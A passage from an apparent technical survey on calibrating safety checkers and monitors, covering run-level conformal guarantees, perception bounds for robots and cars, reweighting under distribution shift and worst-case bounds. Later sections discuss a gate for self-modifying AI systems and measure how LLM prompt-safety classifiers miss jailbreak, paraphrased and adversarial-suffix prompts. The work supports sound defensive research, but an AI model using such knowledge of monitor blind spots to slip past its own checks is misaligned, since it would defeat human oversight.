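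If failures are independent, the probability of at least one failure in 1,000 decisions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. The probability is still at most 63% under the weaker condition that, after any failure-free start to a run, the next decision fails with probability at most 0.1%. The tunnel breaks this condition because failure is certain once the car reaches the exit.

The figure can be much lower when failures cluster. Suppose low sun affects 1% of drives, and the detector fails on 10% of decisions in those drives and never in the others. The average is still 0.1% per decision, but only about 1% of drives contain a failure. The Markov models in the previous two sections allow some clustering, because they assume errors are independent only once the system's state is known.

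To show with the union bound that at most 1% of runs fail, testers must show that at most 0.001% of decisions fail. At 95% confidence, that takes about 300,000 independent decisions without a failure. Decisions from the same run are not independent, so the testers would have to pick one at random from each of 300,000 runs. If they count whole runs instead, they need only 299 runs without a failure to show the same 1% limit at the same confidence. The runs must be independent of one another, but the decisions within a run can depend on each other in any way.

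### One score for each run

Developers can also set a checker's threshold using whole runs. They score each run by its worst moment, then apply conformal calibration to these scores. If the runs are exchangeable, the usual ranking argument applies to them as it does to single cases. A 5% limit requires at least 19 runs. Calibrating each of 1,000 time steps separately, with the 5% divided equally among them, would require at least 19,999 runs.

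The worst moment depends on which error the developers want to limit. For false alarms, as in many of the robot-failure detectors described earlier, it is when the score peaks in a successful run, since one score above the threshold triggers an alarm. For misses, it is the violation that is hardest for the checker to recognise.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a monitor for misses. A pretrained encoder turns each camera frame into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes. An engineer defines a concept with a reference image, such as a close view of an obstacle. The monitor reports the concept whenever the current frame's embedding is within a threshold distance of the reference image's embedding. Embedding temporal logic combines these reports with operators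 such as "always" and "eventually" to express rules such as "never go near the obstacle".

The calibration has three steps:

1. In each labelled run, find the frames in which the concept is truly present.
2. Score the run by the largest distance between any of those frames and the reference.
3. Set the threshold by conformal calibration, so that a new run scores above it with probability at most α.

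The monitor misses a frame in a new run only if that run's score is above the threshold. The paper's theorem therefore guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, the monitor recognises the concept in every frame where it is present.

This suits concepts that the system must avoid. When the concept is a goal, the more dangerous error may be reporting it too early, and a generous threshold makes that more likely. A rule that uses two concepts needs a union bound, so two thresholds with α = 10% each allow up to a 20% chance of a miss.

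Kapoor and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated car and a simulated robot arm, with α = 10%. They compared the conformal threshold with the threshold that gave the best F1 score, which balances precision and recall.

| Concept | Recall, best F1 | Recall, conformal | Precision, best F1 | Precision, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car at the goal | 83% | 93% | 87% | 79% |
| Car near the obstacle | 94% | 92% | 69% | 70% |
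| Arm has grasped the object | 99.9% | 88.3% | 97.1% | 97.6% |
| Arm has placed the object | 100% | 91.6% | 90.1% | 92.6% |

The conformal threshold raised recall only for the goal, although Kapoor and colleagues present it as a way to favour recall. In the other three cases, including the obstacle, the best-F1 threshold was looser than a 10% limit required, so the conformal method set a stricter one.

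These results do not test the theorem directly, because they are measured per frame and the theorem concerns whole runs. With 92% recall, the monitor might miss many frames in a few runs, which would be consistent with the theorem, or one frame in almost every run, which would contradict it. The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. The car experiment had 40 runs available for calibration. Even if all 40 contained the concept, the true share of runs with a missed frame would exceed 10% for 42% of such sets.

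### Proving safety for every error in a calibrated set

Many perception errors do no harm, because the controller corrects them at the next step. Engineers can take this into account by combining calibration with a proof:

1. Calibrate a set that contains every perception error in a new run with probability at least 1 − ε.
2. Prove that the controller keeps the system safe for every sequence of errors within the set.

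The run is then safe with probability at least 1 − ε, because an unsafe run must contain an error outside the set. Errors within a run can depend on one another in any way, since the proof covers even the worst sequence. The true probability of safety may be much higher, because the worst sequence may be very unlikely and an error outside the set may do no harm.

It is hard to make the set small enough for the proof to succeed. Perception is often much worse in some states than in others, so *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible states into M regions and scores each run by its largest error in each region. Each region gets its own error bound and an equal share, α/M, of the permitted failure probability α. The union bound then covers a few regions instead of every time step.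 If α is 5%, seven regions require at least 139 calibration runs, while 90 separate time steps would require at least 1,799.

They tested this on mountain car, a standard simulation in which a car has to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from a blurred image. The researchers used 500 runs to choose the regions and a separate 1,500 to set the bounds. A verifier then calculated the reachable set, which contains every state the car could be in at each step if all errors stay within the bounds.

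| Error bound | Largest reachable set | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| The same everywhere | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| Varies with time | 0.225 | 1,044 s |
| Three optimised regions | 0.203 | 2,084 s |
| Seven optimised regions | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

The car's journey is only about 0.95 long, so the single bound is nearly useless. Using seven regions cut the reachable set to about half the size that the time-based bound gave, but the calculation took five times as long. This result was the best of 24 combinations of settings, and a team that chose its bound this way would need fresh runs to confirm it. To claim safety, engineers must also show that the reachable set contains no unsafe state.

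*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and Turnquist, 2025) reports less conservative results than earlier methods in two case studies.

Engineers can also start with the proof and measure the probability afterwards. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, consider a car that must stay in its lane. They fit a simple function to the network's typical output, then calculate how far the output can stray from it before the controller becomes unsafe. The permitted range is a perception contract. A program-analysis tool proves that the car stays in its lane as long as the network's output stays within this range, but the researchers measure, rather than prove, how often the network meets the contract.

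In simulations of the car and a farm robot, the match was above 90% in some conditions and poor in others. Even a 90% match is weak evidence about a run of 1,000 images, because a single output outside the contract invalidates the proof. Testers could instead count the runs in which every output meets the contract. Because the contract is fixed before the test, 299 runs with no violations would support a claim that at least 99% of runs are safe.

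### Learned safe sets

A proof may require too much computation when a system has many state variables. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability calculates, for every state, how far the system can stay from failure under the best possible control. The states where this margin is positive form the safe set. The computation needed for an exact answer grows exponentially with the number of variables, so *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) trains a network to estimate the margin, along with a policy meant to achieve it.

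An ordinary controller runs the system until the network predicts that the next state has no margin left, and then the learned safe policy takes over. Both the network's margin estimate and the policy can be wrong, so the method has two stages. The first stage uses 10,000 states, each from a different run, to measure how much the network overestimates the margin, and subtracts a conformal correction from its predictions. The second stage freezes the resulting controller, starts N new runs from random states, and counts the number of failures, k.

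According to the paper's theorem, the probability of a safe run follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. The derivation chooses the conformal level after seeing k, but the conformal guarantee requires a level fixed in advance. The 5% point of this distribution is still a valid lower bound with 95% confidence, because it equals the Clopper-Pearson limit. The second stage therefore amounts to an ordinary held-out test in which each case is a run.

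Tabbara and colleagues trained five networks for a simulated car overtaking on a highway. In 50 drives, the ordinary controller failed 23 times. With the individual networks, failures ranged from 1 to 11. An ensemble that used whichever network predicted the largest margin failed twice, which would support an upper limit of 12% on its failure rate.

The worst network also had the largest correction, so its safe policy took over earliest. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that this put the car in states that were rare in the policy's training, when takeovers happened later. If they are right, calibrating the filter to be more cautious made it less safe. The network may also have been worse than the others, since a large correction means it often overestimated safety.

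### How a new controller breaks the calibration

Calibration often changes the controller, which changes the states the system visits and the errors that occur there. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem for a robot that has to avoid chairs. Its perception network draws a box around each chair, and calibration determines how much to enlarge the boxes. Larger boxes make the robot take a different route from the one the guarantee covered, so it sees the chairs from new angles, where the network may do worse.

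Their solution is to score each calibration room by the worst error from any position in it, not just from those the robot visited. In practice, they check a fixed sample of positions that any planner could use. The resulting bound covers any route through these positions, so engineers can change the planner without recalibrating. The calibration rooms must still be drawn independently from the same distribution as the rooms where the robot will operate, and the obstacles must not move.

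With 400 calibration rooms and a target of 85% safe runs, this method enlarged the boxes by 0.73 metres on every side, compared with 0.02 metres for a baseline that limited the average error over rooms and positions. The larger boxes could block the robot's way, but the bound holds from all positions at once, so every enlarged box contains the chair. The robot can combine several views and treat only the area where the boxes overlap as occupied.

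In 30 physical rooms, the robot was safe in 90% of trials with this method, while the baseline led to collisions in half of them. Three failures in 30 are consistent with a true failure rate from 2% to 27%, so the experiment does not confirm the 85% target by itself. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the changed route. The baseline would probably miss its target even on an unchanged route, because it limited an average over positions while the test counted any missed chair in a run. Dixit and colleagues provide more direct evidence from simulations. As they increased the change in route, the baseline had more collisions, but their own method remained robust.

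A change of controller is a covariate shift if it affects which states the system visits but not the distribution of errors in each state. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) assumes such a shift and calculates a robust error bound for each region of states. The bound has to allow for the new controller visiting different parts of the same region.

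*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) handles a series of controllers by adding a margin to the old threshold. The margin is an assumed limit on how much any run's score can rise when one controller replaces another from the same starting state, and the guarantee depends on that limit being correct. If the old threshold is 0.5 metres and the score can rise by at most 0.1 metres, then 0.6 metres is valid for the new controller.

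Other road users may also react to the new controller. A car that keeps a larger gap may encourage others to cut in. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift and looks for a stable safety margin, one that is still correct after everyone has reacted to it. When engineers can do more runs, the simplest remedy is to freeze the controller and test it again, as Tabbara and colleagues do in their second stage.

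### Adaptive conformal inference

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the error bound while the system is running. Let ε be the target error rate and aₜ the error rate that the method aims for at step t. Let eₜ be 1 if the true value falls outside the bound at that step and 0 otherwise. The update is

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(ε − eₜ),

where γ sets the speed of adjustment. After an error, the method aims for a lower error rate, so the bound widens. After each success, the bound narrows slightly.

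The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. If aₜ falls to zero or below, the method uses an unlimited bound, which cannot fail, so aₜ never falls below −γ. For a similar reason, it never rises above 1 + γ. Because aₜ stays in this range, the average error rate over T steps is close to ε. If ε and the starting value of aₜ are both 5% and γ = 0.05, the average over 1,000 steps is within two percentage points of ε.

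The argument doesn't assume exchangeability, so the guarantee holds even if the controller changes or other drivers react to it. But the guarantee covers only the long-run average. With these settings, a run of 1,000 decisions can contain 30 to 70 errors, and the method does not limit the chance that one of them causes a collision. The method may also meet the average partly through steps where the bound is useless. After two errors at the start, it would use an unlimited bound for about 18 steps, which for a pass/flag checker means flagging everything.

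The system must also receive the right answer after each decision. A car that predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second can check the prediction a second later. A chatbot's filter gets this feedback only if someone labels the responses it passed.

*Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal thresholds to detect when conditions change, so that a robot can switch between policies, for example a fast one and a safe one. The method outperformed five baselines in simulated driving and on a four-legged robot. Switching policies also changes the states the robot visits, so a bound on whole runs would need new runs with the switching in place.

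### Limits over unlimited decisions

Any constant failure probability, however small, makes a failure almost certain over enough independent runs, so Scrivens limits the total risk from a gate for self-modifying systems. Under this limit, as noted earlier, a classifier accepts about 87 good modifications in a million steps, while a proof-based gate accepts far more.

The calculation adds up miss rates over time, as the union bound does, and allows a total budget of 1. If every proposed modification were bad, the classifier would have a 63% chance of accepting at least one, which is a poor guarantee. The figure of 87, however, assumes that every proposal is good. If 2% of proposals are bad, the same classifier accepts about 85 good ones and has only a 2% chance of accepting any bad ones. The budget is therefore stricter than it looks when bad proposals are rare, and a looser one would let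 the classifier accept more good modifications.

Scrivens calls the finite-horizon limit universal, but derives its very slow growth only for bell-curve scores. The broader impossibility result also assumes that, in the features available to the classifier, bad modifications occur everywhere good ones do. The proof-based gate in the comparison avoids this overlap because it accepts only modifications that keep the system's parameters within a fixed distance of a version known to be safe, and none of those are bad. A classifier that received the same distance as an input could apply the same rule, so the comparison shows the value of better information at least as much as the value of proof over learning.

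Knowing that everything within that distance is safe still requires a proof, because testing alone cannot show a miss rate of zero. If the miss rates over a million steps can total at most 1, they must average at most one in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence requires the checker to catch about three million test violations without a miss, all from the same source as future violations. A system that keeps modifying itself is unlikely to provide such a stable source.

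Scrivens's largest example, which used the small language model GPT-2, also depends on measurement. Scrivens counted a modification as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its original value. Scrivens estimated the permitted distance from sampled changes, with a safety factor of five, and says the zero miss rate is conditional on that estimate. All 50 test modifications within the distance were safe, but that result alone supports only an upper limit of 5.8% on the unsafe share. For systems with up to 17,408 adjustable parameters, Scrivens reports analytical bounds that do not need the estimate.

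## Reweighting calibration data when the inputs shift

Conformal calibration limits the miss rate only if the violations in deployment resemble those in the calibration set. If only the mix of inputs changes, developers can often correct for this without labelling new cases. They give more weight to the kinds of calibration violation that are more common in deployment and less to the rarer ones.

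The miss rate of the pedestrian detector in the first section rises from 5% to 17% in deployment, where half of all violations happen at night. Suppose the detector misses 18 of the 900 daytime violations and 32 of the 100 night violations in the calibration set. Night violations make up 50% of violations in deployment but 10% in calibration, so each gets a weight of 50/10 = 5. Each daytime violation gets 50/90 = 5/9. The misses have a combined weight of 18 × 5/9 + 32 × 5 = 170 out of a total of 1,000, or 17%.

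### The weighted threshold

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, built such weights into conformal calibration. Let w(x) be how many times likelier a violation with input x is in deployment than in calibration. For a new input x, let W be the total weight of the n calibration violations plus w(x). The threshold is then the highest calibration score t at which

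(w(x) + weight of calibration violations scoring below t) / W ≤ ε.

If every weight is 1, this is the unweighted rule from the earlier section on conformal calibration. Otherwise the threshold varies with the input, because w(x) does. In the pedestrian example with ε = 5%, the calibration misses can have a combined weight of at most about 49 for a new daytime image and 45 for a new night image. At the current threshold their combined weight is 170, so the threshold is far too high for both.

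To see why the rule works, suppose we have all n + 1 violations but don't know which one is new. If they were exchangeable, each would be equally likely to be the new one. After the shift, case i is the new one with probability w(xᵢ)/W, so a night violation is nine times as likely to be new as a daytime violation. Tibshirani and colleagues call this property weighted exchangeability. The checker misses the new violation only if it is among the lowest-scoring cases, whose combined weight is at most εW, so the probability of a miss is at most ε.

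This guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, as in the unweighted case. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) addresses the same choice of threshold when errors differ in severity.

### Why unlabelled inputs are enough

The weights compare violations in deployment with violations in calibration, but nobody has labelled the deployment cases. Under covariate shift, this doesn't matter. Let p(x) and q(x) be the densities of all inputs in calibration and deployment, and let h(x) be the probability that input x is a violation, which stays the same. If the violation rates are π₁ in calibration and π₂ in deployment, the density of violations is p(x)h(x)/π₁ in calibration and q(x)h(x)/π₂ in deployment. Dividing the second by the first gives

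w(x) = q(x)/p(x) × π₁/π₂.

The unknown h(x) has cancelled. The factor π₁/π₂ is also unknown, but it is the same for every input, so it cancels when the rule divides by W. Developers therefore need only q(x)/p(x), which they can estimate from unlabelled inputs.

Suppose 1% of day images and 4% of night images are violations, and the share of night images rises from 10% to 50%. Night images become 5 times as common, while the share of violations that happen at night grows by a factor of 2.6, from 31% to 80%. But a night case gets nine times the weight of a day case whether the weights are based on all images or only on violations. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so it is the same either way.

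Both sets of unlabelled inputs must include acceptable cases at their usual rate. Comparing the calibration violations alone with all deployment inputs would estimate q(x) / (p(x)h(x)), which gives too little weight to the inputs most likely to be violations. Violations that developers collected deliberately cause a similar problem because they may have no matching set of ordinary inputs to compare with deployment.

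The derivation also fails if h(x) changes. *Improving the Sensitivity of Gravitational Wave Detection with Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that, under an unrestricted shift, nobody can reliably estimate the ratio within one class without deployment labels. Label shift is a simpler change: violations become more or less common but look the same as before. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits Podkopaev and Ramdas with a weighted method for that case. A threshold calibrated only on violations already accounts for label shift, so it needs no weights.

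Tibshirani and colleagues estimate q(x)/p(x) by training a classifier to tell deployment inputs from calibration inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability c of coming from deployment, the input's weight is c/(1 − c). They tested this on 1,503 NASA measurements of aerofoil noise, aiming for prediction intervals that contain the true value 90% of the time. After an artificial shift in two of the five input features, ordinary conformal intervals contained the true value 82.2% of the time on average. The true weights raised this to 90.8% and the estimated weights to 91.0%.

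### Inputs that no threshold can protect

A new input's own weight counts towards the limit ε, so a large enough weight can exceed the limit by itself. Suppose there are 199 calibration violations with an average weight of 1, and a new input has a weight of 12. The new input then makes up 12/211, or 5.7%, of the total weight. If ε = 5%, this is already over the limit, so no threshold satisfies the rule and the checker must flag the input whatever its score.

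At this ε, the checker has to flag every input whose weight is more than 1/19 of the combined calibration weight. With 199 violations, the cutoff is about 10.5, and with 999 it is about 53. Flagging every input above the cutoff keeps the miss-rate guarantee but makes the false-alarm rate on those inputs 100%.

### Effective sample size

Unequal weights also make the result less precise, because a few heavy cases dominate it. The effective sample size,

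(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

estimates how many equally weighted cases would give the same precision. Tibshirani and colleagues found that this reduction explained why coverage varied more between trials with weighting. The next table applies the formula to 1,000 calibration violations.

| Night share in calibration | Night share in deployment | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
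| 10% | 50% | 360 |
| 10% | 90% | 123 |
| 10% | 100% | 100 |
| 1% | 50% | 40 |
| 1% | 90% | 12 |

Small shifts in many features can reduce the effective sample size just as much. Suppose the features are independent and follow bell curves, and each one's average moves by half a standard deviation. After reweighting, the 1,000 violations are equivalent to about 780 unweighted ones with one feature, 82 with ten and 7 with twenty.

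*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) proves that the error in weighted coverage shrinks at the usual rate, halving when the data quadruples, if and only if the weights have finite variance. The size of the largest possible weight does not affect that rate. For some shifts that give the weights infinite variance, halving the error can take eight times the data or more.

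The effective sample size can still overstate the precision of the weighted estimate, because the variance in Pournaderi's formula also depends on whether the heavily weighted cases are the ones the checker misses. They are in the pedestrian example, where the weighted estimate of 17% has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. An unweighted sample of 231 violations would give the same standard error, even though the effective sample size is 360.

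### Errors in the estimated weights

With estimated weights, the guarantee holds exactly for the mix of inputs that those weights represent, as *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) explains. The true mix may be different. A theorem by Lei and Candès, restated in *Conformalized Survival Analysis* (2021), accounts for the difference. Applied to violations, with both sets of weights scaled to average 1, it gives

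miss rate ≤ ε + ½ × (average absolute error of the weights).

Suppose the estimated weights imply that 40% of violations happen at night, but the true share is 50%. Half the average error in the weights is then 0.1, so a 5% target guarantees only that the miss rate is at most 15%. The actual increase may be much smaller. If the threshold misses 11% of night violations and 1% of daytime ones, the miss rate is 5% with the estimated shares and 6% with the true ones.

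Calculating this bound requires the true weights. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (2025) estimates the loss of coverage with a second classifier, trained to separate the reweighted distribution from the true one. Good weights should make the two distributions hard to tell apart, but a weak classifier could also fail to separate them.

*Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) studies a method that reports its own miss rate, and finds that weights with a lower average error can make the reported rate less accurate. The reported rate depends only on the share of weight that falls on the missed calibration cases, so errors in those cases' weights matter most. The paper notes that a check for when estimated weights can be trusted is still missing.

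Estimated weights can even give more precise results than the true ones. Suppose that, by chance, only 8% of the calibration cases are night cases instead of the expected 10%. With the true weight of 5, they make up 44% of the total weight instead of 50%. A weight estimated from the same sample would be 50/8 = 6.25, which restores the correct share. Pournaderi proves that precision can improve in this way when developers fit a suitable model of the ratio to the calibration inputs.

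The weight estimates are least reliable where calibration has few inputs and deployment has many. Wang and Goel (2026) stabilise them in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* by fitting weights that cannot exceed a limit B. Clipping understates how common the inputs with the largest weights are in deployment, so they estimate the missing probability and subtract it from the permitted error rate. In one of their examples, the missing probability is 1/(4B). With B = 25, that is one percentage point, so a developer who wants a miss rate of 5% would calibrate for 4%, or slightly less to allow for estimation error.

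Wang and Goel tested this on the task of identifying species in wildlife camera photographs. They ran 30 trials, each calibrated on 20 camera locations and deployed on 20 others, with a target of 80% coverage. Unweighted calibration fell well short of the target on average. Ordinary weighting came close to it, and clipped weighting came equally close with less variation between trials. With clipping, coverage fell significantly below the target when the limit B was 40 or 80, so the benefit depends on choosing a suitable limit.

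### A high-probability version

*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) provides a nested, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee instead of an average one. Its method keeps each calibration case with probability w(x)/b, where b is the largest possible weight, and discards the rest. The cases it keeps are independent draws from the deployment distribution, so the ordinary binomial rule applies to them.

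In the pedestrian example, the largest weight, b, is 5. The method keeps all 100 night violations and one in nine daytime violations, about 200 in total. For 95% confidence in a 5% limit, the threshold is the fifth smallest score among the violations it keeps. On average, the method keeps 1/b of the cases, so with 199 violations and a largest weight of 12, it would keep about 17, far fewer than the 59 needed for the same limit and confidence.

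When the weights are estimated, Park and colleagues calculate an interval for each weight and assume the worst case within it. Cases that the threshold gets wrong receive the highest weight in their interval, and the others receive the lowest. A union bound then adds the error permitted for the intervals to the error permitted for the binomial bound. The intervals also rely on an assumption about how smoothly the input densities vary.

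Park and colleagues tested the method on images in six styles, with 345 possible labels. They calibrated on a mixture of all six styles and deployed on one at a time. They counted an error whenever the prediction set left out the true label, and the limit on the error rate was 10%.

| Deployment images | Unweighted, high-probability | Weighted, average guarantee | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
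| Infographics | 36.3% | 11.4% | 7.8% |
| Paintings | 15.9% | 11.3% | 7.6% |
| Sketches | 14.2% | 11.6% | 7.8% |
| Clip art | 10.5% | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Photographs | 7.9% | 8.7% | 6.8% |
| Quick drawings | 6.9% | 9.7% | 6.7% |

These are averages over 100 trials, so ordinary weighting should have stayed within 10% if its weights had been correct. It exceeded that limit on four styles, probably because of errors in the estimated weights. The stricter method stayed within the limit on all six styles, but its prediction sets for infographics contained an average of 216 of the 345 labels, compared with 36 without weighting. In a pass/flag checker, that loss of precision would cause many more false alarms.

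### A test on safety classifiers

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried weighting on four classifiers that screen prompts for language models. Each classifier gave a set of possible labels for a prompt ("harmless", "harmful" or both). The target coverage, meaning the share of sets that contain the true label, was 90%. The new prompts were all harmful, so if the system flags every prompt whose set is not just "harmless", its miss rate is at most 100% minus the coverage. The table shows coverage on the new prompts before and after weighting.

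| Classifier | Public jailbreak prompts | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Prompts with adversarial suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 82.5% → 98.5% | 39.5% → 78.5% | 58.5% → 60.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 79% → 81% | 36.5% → 37% | 90% → 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54% → 56% | 17.5% → 19% | 63% → 73% |
| ShieldGemma | 69% → 76.5% | 19% → 19.5% | 47% → 53% |

Weighting helped substantially only with DeBERTa, and not on prompts with suffixes that an attack algorithm had optimised against it. The weights were useless for the other three classifiers. Leong had only 300 calibration prompts and estimated the weights from the classifiers' internal representations of each prompt, which have 768 to 4,096 dimensions. With so many dimensions, a simple model can perfectly separate the calibration prompts from the new ones, so it gave every calibration prompt a weight near zero. Leong's code then raised all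 weights below 0.1 to 0.1, which made them equal and cancelled the correction.

The problem was not visible in the effective sample size, which was 300 out of 300 because the weights were equal. A value that high is normally a good sign. Leong's code also fixed the new prompt's own weight at 1. The exact method would have given that prompt a very large weight and would probably have flagged every new prompt.

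In a control test on Text-Moderation, Leong split similar prompts into two groups at random. The model still told the groups apart with 94% accuracy on its training data, but did no better than chance on other prompts. Reducing the representations to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights raised coverage on jailbreak prompts to 88.5% for Llama Guard and 89.5% for ShieldGemma. At 128 dimensions, the weights for both collapsed again.

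These gains are weak evidence that weighting recovers a miss-rate guarantee. All the calibration prompts were harmless, so the original thresholds limited false alarms, not misses, and the derivation above doesn't apply. Leong calls the method a heuristic without a guarantee and did not measure how many sets contained both labels. Coverage could have risen only because the system flagged more prompts of every kind.

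### When reweighting cannot work

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes two requirements of the weighted method: the shift must be a covariate shift, and the ratio must be known or well approximated. A new content policy breaks the first requirement because it changes which answers count as violations. Suppose a chatbot's operator starts counting advice on drug doses as a violation, and such answers make up 20% of violations under the new policy. The checker misses 90% of them because it learned from the old labels, and still misses 5% of the rest. Its miss rate is now 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5% = 22%. But the chatbot's answers are the same as before, so every weight is 1, the threshold doesn't move, and the operator can detect the problem only by collecting new labels.

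Reweighting also requires that any input that can occur in deployment be possible in calibration. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) states this condition formally. Suppose a pedestrian detector's calibration images contain no snow, but 10% of violations in deployment happen in snow, where the detector misses 60% of them. The other violations all become less common by the same factor, so their weights stay equal and reweighting doesn't change the threshold. If the detector misses 5% of those other violations, it misses 10.5% overall.

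In principle, a snow image has an infinite weight, so the checker would flag it, but software often caps the weights. In their aerofoil test, Tibshirani and colleagues limited one classifier's probabilities to between 1% and 99%, because it sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1. This limits the weight c/(1 − c) to at most 99. At ε = 5%, the checker always flags an input with that weight if there are 1,000 calibration violations with an average weight of 1, but may pass it if there are 2,000. Collecting more calibration data without snow could therefore cause the checker to pass snow images. A separate rule that flags any input unlike the calibration data would avoid this, provided it recognises such inputs.

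## Worst-case error over a set of possible shifts

Reweighting works only when developers know how the mix of inputs will change. When they don't, they can assume a limit on how far the deployment distribution will be from the calibration distribution, and calculate the highest miss rate that any distribution within that limit could produce. The set of these distributions is called a ball, and the limit is its radius. The interval models described earlier apply similar worst-case reasoning to a system's transition probabilities.

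### Two worked bounds

The miss rate is the share of violations that the checker misses, so the radius has to limit how far the distribution of violations can move. For example, a checker might have a miss rate m of 1% in calibration.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of cases. The violations that the checker misses are one such set, so if the distance is at most 0.05, a miss rate of 1% can rise by at most five percentage points, to 6%, in deployment. It reaches 6% if 5% of violations, all of which the checker would have caught, are replaced by new ones that it misses.

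The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over deployment violations, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each one is in deployment than in calibration. Sorting the violations into just two groups, missed and caught, cannot increase the divergence. If the divergence is at most 0.05, the deployment miss rate M therefore satisfies

M ln(M/m) + (1 − M) ln((1 − M)/(1 − m)) ≤ 0.05.

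With m = 1%, the left side is 0.041 at M = 5%, 0.050 at 5.5% and 0.059 at 6%, so the miss rate is at most about 5.5%. It reaches this limit if every kind of violation the checker misses becomes 5.5 times as common and the kinds it catches become slightly rarer.

If the 1% is itself a 95% upper bound, both limits hold with 95% confidence.

A radius is hard to interpret unless the developers also state which distance they used. With KL divergence, even the order of the two distributions matters. If the divergence of calibration from deployment is 0.05, rather than that of deployment from calibration, the limit on the error rate is 7.8%.

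### Why small miss rates suffer most

The next table repeats the calculation for other miss rates, with a radius of 0.05 for both distances.

| Miss rate in calibration | Worst case, total variation | Worst case, KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 20.7% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.5% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 2.3% |
| 0.01% | 5.01% | 1.3% |

A miss rate of 10% roughly doubles at worst, but one of 0.01% rises about 500-fold under total variation and 130-fold under KL divergence. Under total variation, the worst-case rate is always five percentage points higher, whatever the original miss rate. Under KL divergence, making rare misses k times as common uses about m(k ln k − k + 1) of the radius, where m is the original miss rate. This amount is proportional to m, so the rarer the misses, the more a shift of a given size can multiply them.

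Extra testing therefore does little to protect against an unknown shift. Showing a miss rate of 0.01% takes about 30,000 violations without a miss, compared with 299 for 1%. Under total variation, the extra tests lower the worst-case miss rate only from 6% to 5.01%.

The bounds are also much looser than a calculation for a known shift. When the pedestrian detector moves to a mix with half of its violations at night, its miss rate rises from 5% to 17%. The total variation distance between the two mixes is 0.4 and the KL divergence is 0.51. If only those distances were known, the upper bounds on the miss rate would be 45% and 38%, respectively.

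### Small shifts overall, large shifts among violations

Because violations are rare, a small change in the mix of all cases can be a large change in the mix of violations. In the table of 10,000 cases, the checker misses 10 of 200 violations. Suppose 100 of the violations it catches are replaced by 100 that it misses. This changes only 1% of all cases but half of the violations, and the miss rate rises from 5% to 55%.

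Developers who can limit only how far the distribution of all cases shifts should apply the bound to the share of all cases that are missed violations. That share was 0.1% before the shift. A shift with a total variation distance of 0.01 can raise it by at most one percentage point, and in this example it rises by that full amount, to 1.1%.

### Robust Validation

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, use these balls to set a threshold. They prove that the worst-case threshold over a ball is an ordinary threshold for a stricter target, which depends only on the type of distance, the radius and the original target. Developers can therefore invert the worst-case formula to find the stricter target, then use conformal calibration as usual.

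Suppose the miss rate must stay below 5% for every shift with a KL divergence of at most 0.05. Solving the equation above for m, with M = 5%, gives 0.81%. Calibrating for 0.81% requires at least 123 violations instead of 19. In the bell-curve model, this stricter target raises the false-alarm rate of the checker in the running example from 10% to about 30%. The guarantee weakens gradually if the true divergence is larger than 0.05. At a divergence of 0.1, the limit on the miss rate is 7.4%. As with ordinary conformal calibration, the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets.

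Cauchois and colleagues also propose a way to estimate the radius from the calibration data. They reason that future data may shift towards the parts of the present data where the model does worst. One version of their method works as follows:

1. Describe each case by a list of numbers and pick many random directions in the space of those numbers.
2. For each direction, find the slab of cases, between two parallel planes, that has the highest error rate and contains at least a share δ of the data.
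3. Set the threshold so that the error rate in the worst slab meets the target for most of the directions, such as 95% of them.
4. Convert that threshold into the radius that would have produced it.

A faster version fits a regression to find the single direction in which the scores get worse, and checks only the regions along it.

This method replaces the unknown radius with an unknown δ. Suppose slabs can separate the pedestrian detector's night violations, which are 10% of the total, from its daytime ones. With δ = 20%, the worst slab contains all the night violations and an equal number of daytime ones, so it has the same mix and the same 17% miss rate as deployment. With δ = 1/3, the value that Cauchois and colleagues used in a synthetic experiment, the worst slab has a miss rate of only 11%, so the method would give too little protection. It also cannot account for snow if the data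 contain none. Cauchois and colleagues call their approach heuristic and regard the right level of robustness as the most glaring open question.

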